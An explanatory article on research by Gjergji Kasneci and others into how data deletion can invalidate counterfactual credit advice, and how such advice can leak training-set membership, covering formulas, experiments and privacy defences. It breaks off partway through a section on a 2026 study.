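# Gjergji Kasneci on the conflict between explanations, data deletion and privacy

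## Which rights are said to conflict, and what did Kasneci contribute?

Gjergji Kasneci is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who works on transparency, robustness and fairness in machine learning. Part of his research concerns a possible conflict between two protections for people subject to automated decisions: an explanation they can act on, and the deletion of their personal data. Lending is the usual example. A bank uses a statistical model to score a credit application and refuses it. The bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with three credit cards instead of five, so she starts closing accounts. In the same month, another customer, whose record is one of the thousands used to train the model, asks the bank to delete his data. If the bank removes his record and retrains the model, the scoring rule changes while the applicant is still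 following advice based on the old one.

### The concepts

The bank's remark about the credit cards is a counterfactual explanation, which states how a person's data would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. A refusal usually has several such explanations. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) includes a stylised table, taken from earlier work, in which the applicant could also have changed the decision by cutting her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

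Algorithmic recourse, or recourse for short, is a counterfactual explanation given as advice on what a person can change to turn a refusal into an approval. The change must be one she can make, and it must lead to approval when she reapplies. A counterfactual explanation that isn't meant as advice can be useful just by showing how the model treats files similar to the applicant's.

The other customer relies on the right to be forgotten, which is the right to have one's personal data erased under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Deleting his row from a database is easy, but removing its influence from the trained model is harder, because his record helped set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it scores everyone.

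Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if its developers had never used certain data. The straightforward way is to retrain it from scratch without that data. Much of the research is on updates that take less computation and produce the same model, or one close to it.

Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given person's record was in its training data. Attackers can often do this because models tend to fit the records they were trained on better than new ones. Membership can itself be sensitive information. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

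Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by a number epsilon (ε), on how much any one person's data can change what a system outputs. If two data sets differ only in one person's record, the probability of any output under one may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, or about 1.1 times for ε = 0.1. Developers usually meet this limit by adding random noise during training, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

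### The recourse problem

In words, the problem is to reach the target score at the smallest cost, changing only what the person can change. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, which introduces a software library for comparing recourse methods, put it this way:

minimise c(x, x + δ) over all δ in A, subject to f(x + δ) > θ

Here x is the applicant's file as a list of numbers, δ the change to it, and f(x + δ) the score of the changed file. The threshold θ separates refusal from approval, and c measures the effort the change requires, commonly as a distance between the two files. The set A contains the admissible changes, so that nobody is advised to become younger or change sex.

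The standard method, SCFE, which Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the strict threshold with a penalty:

minimise (f(x + δ) − s)² + λ · d(x, x + δ) over all δ in A

The first term moves the score towards a target s, the second keeps the distance d between the old and the new file small, and λ sets their relative weight.

For a linear score, in which every feature counts with a fixed weight, the problem has an exact solution if d is the squared straight-line distance and every change is admissible:

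δ = (s − w·x) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

The advice therefore always points in the direction of the weights w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of debt repaid adds 3 points, each unit of savings adds 4, and the applicant is 10 points short. With λ close to zero, she should repay 1.2 units and save 1.6, because 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. This is the smallest change that suffices, and it puts her exactly at the target. But the weights come from the training data. If a refit lowers the weight on savings to 3.9 and changes nothing else, the same changes add only 9.84 points and she misses the target again.

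Many methods calculate the cost term as if features were independent, although income, for instance, depends on how long someone has held a job. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that such methods underestimate the cost of a change. Causal methods could in principle do better, but they usually require the lender to know how an applicant's features affect one another, and lenders rarely do.

### From SCHUFA to recourse research

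Kasneci came to these questions from the credit business. He earned his doctorate in 2009 with work on graph-based mining and semantic search, then went to Microsoft Research in Cambridge and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. In 2014 he joined SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, where he was chief technology officer from 2017 to 2022, according to his TUM faculty profile, *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*. From 2018 he also led a research group at Tübingen. SCHUFA seconded him there and committed 1.25 million euros over five years, according to the University of Tübingen's 2018 announcement, *SCHUFA und Universität Tübingen kooperieren bei KI-Forschung*. He moved to Munich as Professor of Responsible Data Science on 1 April 2023.

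A credit bureau paid for research on how to explain credit decisions, and Klaus Broelemann, a co-author of the first two papers below, also worked at SCHUFA. According to the press release, the university kept its freedom of research. The two papers used public credit data sets, and their findings are inconvenient for lenders because they concern advice that is unrealistic or stops working.

The first is *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019), presented at the Web Conference in 2020. It starts from a weakness of the smallest-change approach: the closest profile that the model would approve may not describe a plausible person. Its example is a 22-year-old without a college degree whom a bank has refused. With one method, she would be told to cut her credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raise her savings from $200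 to $600. With another, she would be told to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and reduce her loans elsewhere from five to two.

Their own method, C-CHVAE, keeps the advice realistic by using an autoencoder, a generative model made of two neural networks. An encoder compresses each customer's file into a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds a file from them. To find advice, C-CHVAE compresses the applicant's file, shifts the compressed numbers slightly at random, decodes the result and checks whether the lender's model would now approve the application. If no candidate passes, it widens the search. Because the decoder has learned from real files, its output tends to resemble a real customer's file. The search uses features that cannot change, such as age, to favour people similar to the applicant.

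C-CHVAE needs only the lender's yes-or-no decision, so it works with any type of model. SCFE also needs gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes when each feature changes slightly. This limits its use in credit scoring. SCHUFA has named logistic regression and gradient tree boosting as its methods, and the score from a set of decision trees moves in jumps, so it has no useful gradients.

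On two credit data sets, the advice from C-CHVAE was closer to the records of correctly approved customers than the advice from three rival methods. On one measure of how often advice lands on an outlier, it did better by up to 20 percentage points. But realistic advice was generally harder to follow, which Pawelczyk and colleagues measured by how many percentiles a person must move up or down within the population on each feature.

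The second paper, on predictive multiplicity, brought the research close to the deletion problem. Predictive multiplicity means that several different models predict about equally well, so the choice among them is nearly arbitrary. Solon Barocas and colleagues had pointed out that counterfactual explanations rely on the unstated assumption that the model stays the same. Pawelczyk and colleagues studied what happens to the applicant when the model changes. They generated advice under one model and tested it on others whose error rates lay within about five percentage points, using linear models and random forests (large sets of decision trees). They called the extra effort that a new model requires of someone who already has advice "negative surprise".

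Advice from the generative method still worked after the switch more often than smallest-change advice in every comparison but one, a move from random forests to linear models on one data set. It again required larger changes. One case from the experiments suggests why smallest-change advice is fragile. A 36-year-old borrower had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. A smallest-change method advised one fewer delay of 30 to 59 days and two more delays of 60 to 89 days. The generative method set all the late payments to zero, as in the files of reliable borrowers, though a borrower can presumably improve such a record only by paying on time until the old entries lapse.

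The experiment covers three methods, one of them the authors' own, and two data sets, so it supports a tendency more than a general rule. The paper also warns that trust in automated decisions suffers if applicants must do more than promised because the lender has updated its model. Its authors knew of no legal framework for such cases. In their scenarios the lender changes the model for its own reasons, but a stranger's deletion request can also trigger a change.

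The third step was the CARLA library, which Kasneci co-wrote as one of two equal senior authors. It gave eleven recourse methods a common interface and compared them on the same data. With a neural network trained on census income data, SCFE found a successful change for only half of the people concerned, and a method that approximates the network by a linear model did so for 28 percent, while the others succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. CARLA's overview lists SCFE as unable to hold features such as age fixed, so the standard method does not always meet the requirement expressed by the set A in the formula. The deletion study and the privacy study both used CARLA's implementations in their experiments.

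### Who wrote the two papers

Martin Pawelczyk, Tobias Leemann, Asia Biega of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and Kasneci wrote the deletion paper, *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*. A footnote lists Biega and Kasneci as equal senior authors. The four posted the paper in August 2022 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023. Its best-known result is that removing two training records can invalidate up to 95 percent of the recourse a system has issued.

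In their membership inference paper, *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel (2022) found that the distance between a refused person's file and the advice can reveal whether the file was in the training data. Lakkaraju and Neel work at Harvard University. Kasneci is not an author of the paper, which appeared in 2023 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS).

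The two papers are easy to confuse because Pawelczyk is the first author of both and was Kasneci's doctoral student. The University of Tübingen's repository entry for his thesis, *On the Generation of Realistic and Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), lists Kasneci as advisor and 19 June 2023 as the acceptance date. The thesis abstract covers the work described above: realistic recourse, the robustness of recourse to deletion requests, and the benchmark library. Pawelczyk was also a research associate at Harvard during his doctorate, and later a postdoctoral scholar there under Lakkaraju and Neel. Lakkaraju and Kasneci also co-authored a 2023 paper on recourse for people who carry out the advice imprecisely.

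The conclusions of the membership inference paper are still not Kasneci's own. He published separately on membership inference, with Leemann and Pawelczyk, in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023). His Munich group still lists privacy and machine unlearning among its themes, and TUM's *Our Research Focus in Responsible Data Science* records a keynote by him on recourse in October 2025.

The papers concern two separate conflicts. Deletion can make explanations invalid. For example, when a bank erases one customer's record, the advice that other people are following can stop working. Explanations can also leak data, because someone who has a refused person's file and the bank's advice can try to infer whether the bank trained its model on that person.

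## Can deleting a few people's data break the advice given to others?

In the deletion paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues studied the most harm that deleting a few training records can do to people who already have advice. The harm is recourse invalidation, which means that advice fails because the model changed before the person followed it. They assumed that the lender refits the model without the deleted records, so the failures they describe result from deletion done correctly.

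### Two measures of the damage

Outcome instability is the change in the score of the advised profile when the new model replaces the old one:

Δ = |f_old(x\*) − f_new(x\*)|

x\* is the file the applicant would have after following the advice. If f gives only a yes or a no, Δ is 1 when the advice has stopped working and 0 when it still works. The average of Δ over all applicants is the share of advice that has stopped working.

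For action instability, the lender calculates fresh advice under the new model, and the measure is the distance between the old advice and the new:

Φ = ‖x\*_old − x\*_new‖

Suppose, as an invented example, that a lender scores applicants on a single feature, using a line through the origin fitted by least squares to three past customers. Their data are (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 5), where the second number is the outcome, so the slope is 2. Approval takes a score of at least 4, so the lender tells an applicant with a feature value of 1 to raise it to 2. If the lender then deletes the customer at (2, 5), the slope falls to 1. An applicant who followed the advice would now score 2 instead of 4, and would need a feature value of 4 to be approved. If the lender instead deletes one of the customers at (1, 1), the slope rises to 2.2 and a feature value of 2 is still enough for approval.

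If the lender instead has 100 copies of each point, deleting one customer at (2, 5) lowers the slope only to 1.9966. The advised profile then scores 3.993, so the lender still refuses the applicant, but reaching 2.0034 would be enough for approval. A yes-or-no measure of whether the advice fails gives the same result as with three customers, but action instability falls from 2 to 0.0034.

### Which records matter most

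For a linear model fitted by least squares, Pawelczyk and colleagues proved a limit on how far one deletion can move the score:

Δ ≤ ‖x\*‖ · max ‖dᵢ‖, with dᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

The vector dᵢ is the influence of record i, the difference between the model's weights with and without that record. X is the table of all training files, and xᵢ is the file for record i. The residual rᵢ is how far the model's prediction is from the record's true outcome. The leverage hᵢᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how atypical the file is. The most influential records are atypical and poorly fitted. A record the model fits perfectly has no influence, however atypical, because its residual is zero.

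In the three-customer example, the line misses every point by 1, so the points differ in influence only because some are more atypical than others. The point (2, 5) has a leverage of 2/3 and an influence of 1, while each (1, 1) point has a leverage of 1/6 and an influence of −0.2. With 100 copies of each point, the leverage of a single (2, 5) point drops to 1/150 and its influence to 0.0034.

Pawelczyk and colleagues derived the limit on action instability under some simplifying assumptions. It also depends on the largest influence, which is multiplied by a constant and by the ratio of the size of the applicant's file to the size of the model's weights.

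They also extended the limit on Δ to very wide two-layer neural networks. As the width grows towards infinity, such a network behaves like a regression on the similarity between a new file and each training file, as measured by the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The effect of a deletion then has an exact formula, in which an influence term plays the same role as dᵢ.

### Searching for the worst deletions

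These limits cover one deletion at a time. Finding the worst set of several deletions is much harder, because records can matter in combination, and 8,000 records contain about 270 million billion different sets of five. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof turns the knapsack problem, picking the most valuable items that stay under a weight limit, into a choice of records to delete. The proof relies on a scoring function built for the purpose, so it does not show whether the search is hard for an ordinary linear model.

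In practice they used a greedy search. It deletes each record in turn, refits the model, and counts how much of the advice fails. It keeps the most damaging deletion, then repeats the process on the remaining records. They also tried a faster method that gives each record an adjustable weight and uses gradients to find which records to remove. A greedy search can overlook records that do harm only when deleted together, so the worst case may be worse than the results suggest.

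### What the experiments found

The main experiments used two data sets. One is a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, from which the model predicts first-year grades. The other, HELOC, concerns the repayment of home-equity credit lines. Anyone who scored below the median counted as needing advice on how to reach it. The advice came from three methods, SCFE, DICE and CEM. DICE generates several different suggestions, and CEM uses a generative model to keep suggestions close to real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues deleted up to 14 records and compared the result with deleting the same number at random.

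The paper gives different numbers of deletions for its headline failure rate of up to 95 percent. The number is two in the abstract, one in the introduction, and, in the discussion of the results, five for linear models and roughly nine for the wide-network model. The last two are the safest to quote because they accompany the experimental results. In each case, "up to" means the worst combination of data set and method.

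Deleting chosen records always invalidated much more advice than deleting random ones. Linear models had more advice invalidated than wide networks when the records were chosen, but slightly less when they were random. In a further test on a real network with 10,000 hidden units, deleting the records that were critical for the NTK model invalidated up to 30 percentage points more of the advice than random deletion did.

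Pawelczyk and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by removing the 15 most critical records before training. When they ran the search again, the failure rate fell by at most 6 percentage points, because the search found other records to delete.

### How large is the shortfall?

Even when 95 percent of the advice fails, people may miss the target only slightly. In these experiments the weight on keeping changes small was close to zero, and the software stopped as soon as it found a change that worked. Advice produced this way tends to end just past the threshold, where a slight fall in everyone's score can invalidate nearly all of it at once. Likewise, in the example with 300 customers, every applicant is advised to reach 2, so one deletion invalidates all the advice, although each person falls short by less than 0.2 percent of the required score.

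The applicant who falls short is still refused, but the 95 percent figure is a count of failures and doesn't measure their size. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured action instability only for SCFE, where chosen deletions moved the advice significantly further than random ones.

Standard advice is also fragile when nobody is trying to break it. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested eight methods, including two baselines, on small neural networks and four data sets. The networks were changed in eight ways, including retraining from a new random start, retraining on resampled data, and randomly deleting 1, 5 or 10 percent of the training records. The random deletions altered only 1.87 percent of the models' predictions on average, and none of the eight kinds of change altered more than 5 percent. Yet averaged over all eight kinds, advice from the standard method of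 Wachter and colleagues survived only 52 percent of the time on HELOC and between 59 and 68 percent of the time on the other three data sets.

### Who asks for deletion?

The greedy search requires the complete training set and the advice given to every applicant, which a lender has but a customer who wants his data erased does not. The search is therefore useful to a lender for testing its own system, but it is a poor predictor of what customers will do.

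Random deletion is also a poor prediction of which data people will ask to remove. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out that requests depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles, and on the data itself. They distinguish requests fixed in advance from requests that respond to earlier updates of the model, and people who act alone from people who coordinate and know the whole training set. In one of their examples, the members of a guild of romance authors vote to withdraw all their books together.

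They measured how deletions affected the accuracy of an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. After 9,000 random deletions, its accuracy was 83.2 percent. When they ranked the pictures once at the start by estimated contribution to accuracy and deleted the highest-ranked first, accuracy fell to 81.6 percent. When they recalculated the ranking after each batch of deletions, it fell to 62.7 percent. Requests modelled on individual privacy worries, where the people easiest to identify as members of the training set leave first, had about the same effect as random deletion.

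If recourse behaves similarly, independent requests should usually do much less harm than the greedy search. Real requests may be more harmful than independent ones, though, because a borrower whom the model has badly misjudged may be more likely than others to want his data erased, and a poorly fitted record tends to be influential. Neither study used real deletion requests, so how often this happens at actual lenders is unknown.

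### Advice with a safety margin

A direct reply to the deletion paper came from Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method, ROCERF, looks for the smallest change that still leads to approval after the deletion of any k of the n training records. Checking every possible set of k would take far too long, so ROCERF estimates for each record how much its deletion would move the score of a candidate profile. It then adds up the k most harmful effects and accepts the profile only if

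f(x) + (1/n) · (sum of the k most negative effects at x) ≥ margin for error

This works because, to a first approximation, the combined effect of several deletions is the sum of their separate effects. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of records.

For regularised logistic regression, Krishna and colleagues proved that advice with a suitable margin for error stays valid after any k deletions, provided that such advice exists. The margin adds at most kC / (n‖w‖) to the distance the applicant must cover, where C does not depend on n. In the example, the extra distance falls from 0.0034 with 100 copies of each point to 0.00033 with 1,000. When a lender has plenty of data and few deletion requests, a small margin is enough even for the worst deletions.

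Their experiments used a milder test, deleting between 0.5 and 5 percent of the records at random, 100 times for each setting, and retraining the model. With logistic regression, ROCERF's advice remained valid in 100 percent of cases in almost all settings, while SCFE did much worse even after the smallest deletions. The table shows the average distance between the applicant's file and the advice. ROAR is an earlier method that protects advice against small changes in the model's parameters.

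| Model and data set | SCFE | ROCERF | ROAR | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, German Credit | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 8.51 |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS (bail) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 5.93 |
| Logistic regression, Adult (income) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 3.79 |
| Neural network, German Credit | 1.18 | 2.76 | 3.84 | 4.45 |
| Neural network, COMPAS (bail) | 0.97 | 3.07 | 1.09 | 5.98 |
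| Neural network, Adult (income) | 1.00 | 4.06 | 4.07 | 8.83 |

With logistic regression, protecting the advice against deletions makes the required changes about 10 percent larger on Adult and 65 percent larger on German Credit. With neural networks, the changes at least double in size, and on Adult they quadruple. Krishna and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind their guarantee for non-linear models are strong for neural networks, and they suggest applying ROCERF to a linear approximation of the network around each applicant. C-CHVAE, which Kasneci helped develop to give realistic advice, required the largest changes throughout. With logistic regression, its advice still failed more often than ROCERF's on COMPAS and Adult, so realistic advice does not necessarily survive deletions.

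In their experiments, Krishna and colleagues set k to 0.5 percent of the training set on every data set. This kept k/n constant, so the results cannot show that the extra cost shrinks as data grows. They also set the margin for error to zero, but the proof requires one large enough to cover the approximation. The perfect scores are therefore evidence about random deletions, while the claim about deliberately chosen deletions depends on the theorem.

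### Newer methods and their price

Later methods protect advice against model changes, whatever their cause. BetaRCE, published by Ignacy Stępka and colleagues in 2025, trains a sample of alternative models and moves the advice until it is very likely to work under most of them. In tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba, its advice on HELOC survived 97.8 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the standard method, but lay about twice as far from the applicant's file. RobX, a more cautious method, reached 100 percent at a slightly greater distance. Methods designed for small shifts in a network's parameters were less dependable. Advice from one of them survived 94 percent of such shifts on a breast cancer data set but only 11 percent of retrainings from a new random start.

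Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, require advice to work under all models that fit the data almost as well as the current one. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the current weights. For a linear model the condition is then a simple formula:

w·x − √(2τ · xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ s

The first term is the current score, and s is the score to reach. The square root is the safety margin, where τ is the loss of fit the lender tolerates and H describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. The expression xᵀH⁻¹x closely resembles the leverage in the deletion bound, so advice that leads to an unusual profile needs a larger margin. After a few deletions, the refitted model will often still be inside the set, but the guarantee covers only the ellipsoid.

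Larger margins affect some people more than others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) reports 7,020 experiments on 39 data sets, which found that more durable advice steers people towards profiles where approvals are already common. These profiles tend to be typical of the majority, and the effort needed to follow the advice rose more for minority groups.

They suggest that the lender should help keep existing advice valid. When it updates its model, it could train several equally good candidates and choose the one that preserves the most advice. If a piece of advice works under half of all good models, the chance that it works under at least one of ten independent candidates is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. The real gain is smaller because the lender can deploy only one model for everybody, and Ganesh and colleagues could not always find a model that preserved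 all the advice.

Choosing a model because it agrees with old advice can bring back some of the influence that the deletion was meant to remove, a problem they do not discuss. In the example with 300 customers, a lender could honour all its advice by keeping the slope at 2 instead of changing it to 1.9966, and the total squared error would rise by only about 0.002 percent. But the slope of 2 comes from the old model, which the deleted record helped to fit.

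### Would differential privacy help?

Pawelczyk and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that differential privacy would help keep advice stable when other people's data is deleted. Their bounds show that advice is stable when no single record has much influence on the model, and differential privacy limits that influence.

However, a lender that retrains a private model normally draws new random noise. In *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) showed that this noise can reverse decisions about individuals even when the training data stay the same. In their experiments, stronger privacy always increased disagreement between retrained models, and some demographic groups were affected more than others.

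The simplest private method they analysed fits the weights and then adds random noise to each. The noise must be proportional to the largest change any one record could make to the weights. With a privacy limit of ε = 0.5 and a one-in-100,000 allowance for exceeding it, the noise's standard deviation is nearly ten times that change. The noise from a routine retraining can therefore move the score much more than a single deletion would. A profile exactly on the threshold has a 50% chance of approval after retraining, whatever the level of privacy.

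So the conjecture holds only in a limited sense. Under differential privacy, advice fails about as often after one person's data is deleted as after retraining on unchanged data, but both failure rates may be high. To make the advice dependable, the lender would still need a safety margin, which with this method must grow in proportion to the noise.

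## Can an explanation reveal whose data trained the model?

If deleting a record would change the model, that record has left a trace in it. In their membership inference paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for this trace in the advice a lender gives a refused applicant. Finding it may reveal that the applicant once borrowed from that lender.

### Why the distance is informative

Training tends to push the decision boundary between refusals and approvals away from the training records. A refused person whose record was in the training data therefore tends to need a larger change to be approved than a similar person whose record was not. If a method such as SCFE finds the smallest possible change and every change is admissible, the distance between her record and the changed record it suggests equals her distance from the boundary.

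For a model fitted by least squares, the effect of one record on its own score has an exact formula:

f_with(x) = f_without(x) + h · (y − f_without(x))

The two scores come from models fitted with and without the person's record, y is her recorded outcome, and h is the leverage from the deletion bound. As an invented example, suppose approval requires 50 points, she would score 40 if her record were left out, and she defaulted, which counts as 0. With a leverage of 0.2, including her record lowers her score to 32, so her distance from approval grows from 10 to 18 points. With a leverage of 0.005, it grows only to 10.2. If she had repaid, including her record would raise her score instead, so a long distance is not a reliable sign of membership for everyone.

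### Two tests for membership

In the simple test, the attacker measures the distance between the person's file and the advice and guesses "member" if that distance exceeds a threshold. This requires the person's complete file and one piece of advice. The weakness of this test is that some people are far from approval under any model, for instance because they have heavy debts.

The likelihood-ratio test corrects for this. The attacker collects similar data from the same population, trains several "shadow models" on it without the person's record, and generates advice for her from each. The distances between this advice and her file show how far away the lender's advice would usually be if the lender had not used her record. The attacker fits a normal distribution to the logarithms of these distances and guesses "member" if the lender's actual advice is unusually far from her file. A full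 likelihood ratio would also require models trained with her record, but the attacker would have to train new ones for every person, so Pawelczyk and colleagues left them out.

They also assumed that the attacker knows how the lender trains its model and generates its advice. But neither test requires the person's true outcome, such as whether she repaid her loan. Older attacks need it to check whether the model's error on her record is suspiciously low.

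Both tests work only on people the lender refuses, because only they receive advice. In *SoK*, a systematic review of 25 studies of attacks through explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) recommend stating who requests the explanation, whose data it concerns and who the attacker is. An applicant who tests her own advice learns only about herself. To harm her, someone else must submit her file or obtain both the file and the advice.

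### What the experiments found

Pawelczyk and colleagues drew 10,000 records from each of three data sets. Adult contains census data on income, HELOC is the home-equity credit data from the deletion study, and Diabetes contains hospital records used to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. They trained a neural network on 5,000 records and gave the attacker the other 5,000 to train shadow models. They produced the advice with SCFE, the generative method C-CHVAE, and a random search that widens around the applicant's record until it finds an approved profile.

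The table shows the results of the likelihood-ratio test. The AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the share of members the test finds when it wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members. Guessing would find 1 percent of members at that rate. An attack that identifies a few people with confidence can do harm even if it fails on everyone else.

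| Data set | Recourse method | AUC | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | SCFE | 0.499 | 1.58% |
| Adult | Random search | 0.510 | 0.95% |
| Adult | C-CHVAE | 0.507 | 1.34% |
| HELOC | SCFE | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| HELOC | Random search | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| HELOC | C-CHVAE | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| Diabetes | SCFE | 0.505 | 1.13% |
| Diabetes | Random search | 0.505 | 1.59% |
| Diabetes | C-CHVAE | no advice found | no advice found |

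Only the HELOC dataset leaked clearly, and the C-CHVAE method leaked most. Results for Adult and Diabetes stayed close to chance with every method. How much an attacker gains from the 5.13 percent depends on how common members are. In the experiments, each person had an even chance of being a member, and at that rate about 84 percent of the people flagged would be members. If only one person in a hundred were a member, about 5 percent of those flagged would be members.

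With C-CHVAE, a short distance indicated membership, so Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the test. They attribute the short distances to generative models' tendency to produce profiles closer to their training records than to other records, which can outweigh the effect of the boundary. The feature that makes the advice realistic may therefore also reveal whose records were used in training.

### What makes a model leak

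The HELOC model was heavily overfitted, with 100 percent accuracy on its training records and 67 percent on new ones. But overfitting alone does not explain the leak, because the Diabetes model had a wider gap (91 percent against 53 percent) and leaked almost nothing.

The number of features also affects how well the attacks work. In tests on synthetic data, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained logistic regression models on 5,000 records and generated advice with SCFE. As they raised the number of features from 100 to 7,000, the distances for members and non-members moved apart and the attacks improved. With many features, the distance tests could outperform attacks that use the true outcome and the model's error. With neural networks, a larger network did not help the attacker when there were 50 features, but it greatly helped the likelihood-ratio test when there were 150.

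One possible reason is leverage, which measures how much a record affects its own score. In a least-squares model with fewer features than records, the average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of records. For 5,000 records, it rises from 0.02 with 100 features to 0.2 with 1,000. With HELOC's 23 features it would be below 0.005, which suggests that the leak there came from the flexibility of the neural network and from the generative model.

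On the real data sets, Pawelczyk and colleagues compared their tests only with guessing. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the right comparison is with the same attacker without the explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues' results show that advice can carry information about membership, but not how much it adds to what an attacker could learn from the lender's decision or score alone.

### What differential privacy guarantees

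If the whole process that produces the advice is differentially private, the share of members an attacker finds is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the attacker finds at most 2.7 percent of members. An attack as strong as the best one on HELOC is possible only if ε is above about 1.6.

From this, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived a limit on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of members and non-members that the attacker classifies correctly:

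balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

A random guess about whether a record was in the training data has a 0.5 chance of being right. Differential privacy limits an attacker's chance to about 0.55 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at ε = 1 and 0.98 at ε = 3. These limits are somewhat loose, because differential privacy also restricts how well the attacker can recognise non-members. Using both restrictions gives a limit of e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 at ε = 1 but still 0.95 at ε = 3. An ε of 3 or more therefore guarantees little privacy, although actual attacks may fall well short of the limit.

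The guarantee must cover everything the lender calculates from its customers' data. If a recourse method uses only the trained model, training the model privately is enough, because further calculations on a private result cannot weaken the guarantee. C-CHVAE also trains an autoencoder on customers' files, so the lender would have to train that privately too.

Besides the loss of accuracy, Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training could make advice harder to follow by moving the decision boundary, but they did not test this.

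### Private recourse methods

Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, tested two defences for logistic regression with ε at 0.5 and 1. One trains the model with differential privacy and then calculates the advice as usual. The balanced accuracy of the attacks fell to about 0.5, but the model had also learned little that it could leak, since its accuracy on new HELOC records fell from 85 percent to 53 and 56 percent.

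Their other defence leaves the model unchanged and adds random noise to the applicant's estimated probability of a good outcome before calculating the advice. It also reduced the attacks' accuracy to roughly chance, without reducing the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues state that it satisfies differential privacy, but their argument has a gap because the last step multiplies the noisy result by the model's weights. Those weights come from ordinary training, so the direction of the advice still reveals information that the noise does not protect.

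The noise also makes the advice unreliable. Suppose an applicant's estimated probability is 30 percent and approval requires 50 percent. With ε = 1, the noise raises her estimate above 50 percent about four times in ten, and following the formula's advice would then move her away from approval.

In *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Pentyala, Sharma and colleagues protect the explanation method as well as the model. They start from FACE, which guides an applicant to approval through a series of intermediate profiles. These profiles are real training records, so FACE discloses customers' data directly. Pentyala and colleagues instead group the records into clusters, add noise to the cluster centres and build the path from the noisy centres. They also train the model privately, and the total ε is the sum of the ε values for the two steps. The lender can then answer any number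 of requests without further loss of privacy. On public financial data, the paths were more realistic than paths built from noisy records or from private synthetic data.

### Attacks without access to the model

A lender might try to prevent these attacks by limiting how often anyone can request advice. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who never contacts the lender and has only the targeted person's file, 500 reference records from the same population, and a collection of advice given to other people. They treated this advice as synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, and combined six existing attacks on such data. Several of these attacks check whether the artificial records are unusually close to the targeted person's file.

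On COMPAS, a data set of 6,172 criminal defendants, the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the recourse method. On HELOC and two income data sets it was between 0.49 and 0.53. COMPAS has only eight features, so a model can leak even when it uses few features. Babaei and colleagues suggest that small data sets leak more because models memorise them more easily. They also conclude that methods built on real training records are the most vulnerable, but the highest AUC on COMPAS came from SCFE, which is not built on real records.

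A low AUC does not prove that the advice is safe. One of the four recourse methods returned some customers' real training records unchanged as advice, yet the attack still did poorly on average, with an AUC of only 0.51 on Adult and 0.53 on HELOC.

Babaei and colleagues also repeated the 2023 likelihood-ratio test. They got an AUC of 0.47 with SCFE on HELOC, compared with 0.58 in the original study. Their model reached 72 percent accuracy on new records, compared with 67 percent for the original, which fits the idea that overfitting contributed to the leak. Their description of the test reverses the direction of the guess, as does the pseudocode in the 2023 paper, but this matters little because reversing an AUC of 0.47 gives only 0.53.

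### Does private training still work when the lender explains its decisions?

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) tested differential privacy against an attacker who had both the model's predictions and counterfactual explanations. They used brainwave recordings and Wi-Fi signals for indoor location. The attacker trained shadow models and then a separate model to recognise members of the training data.

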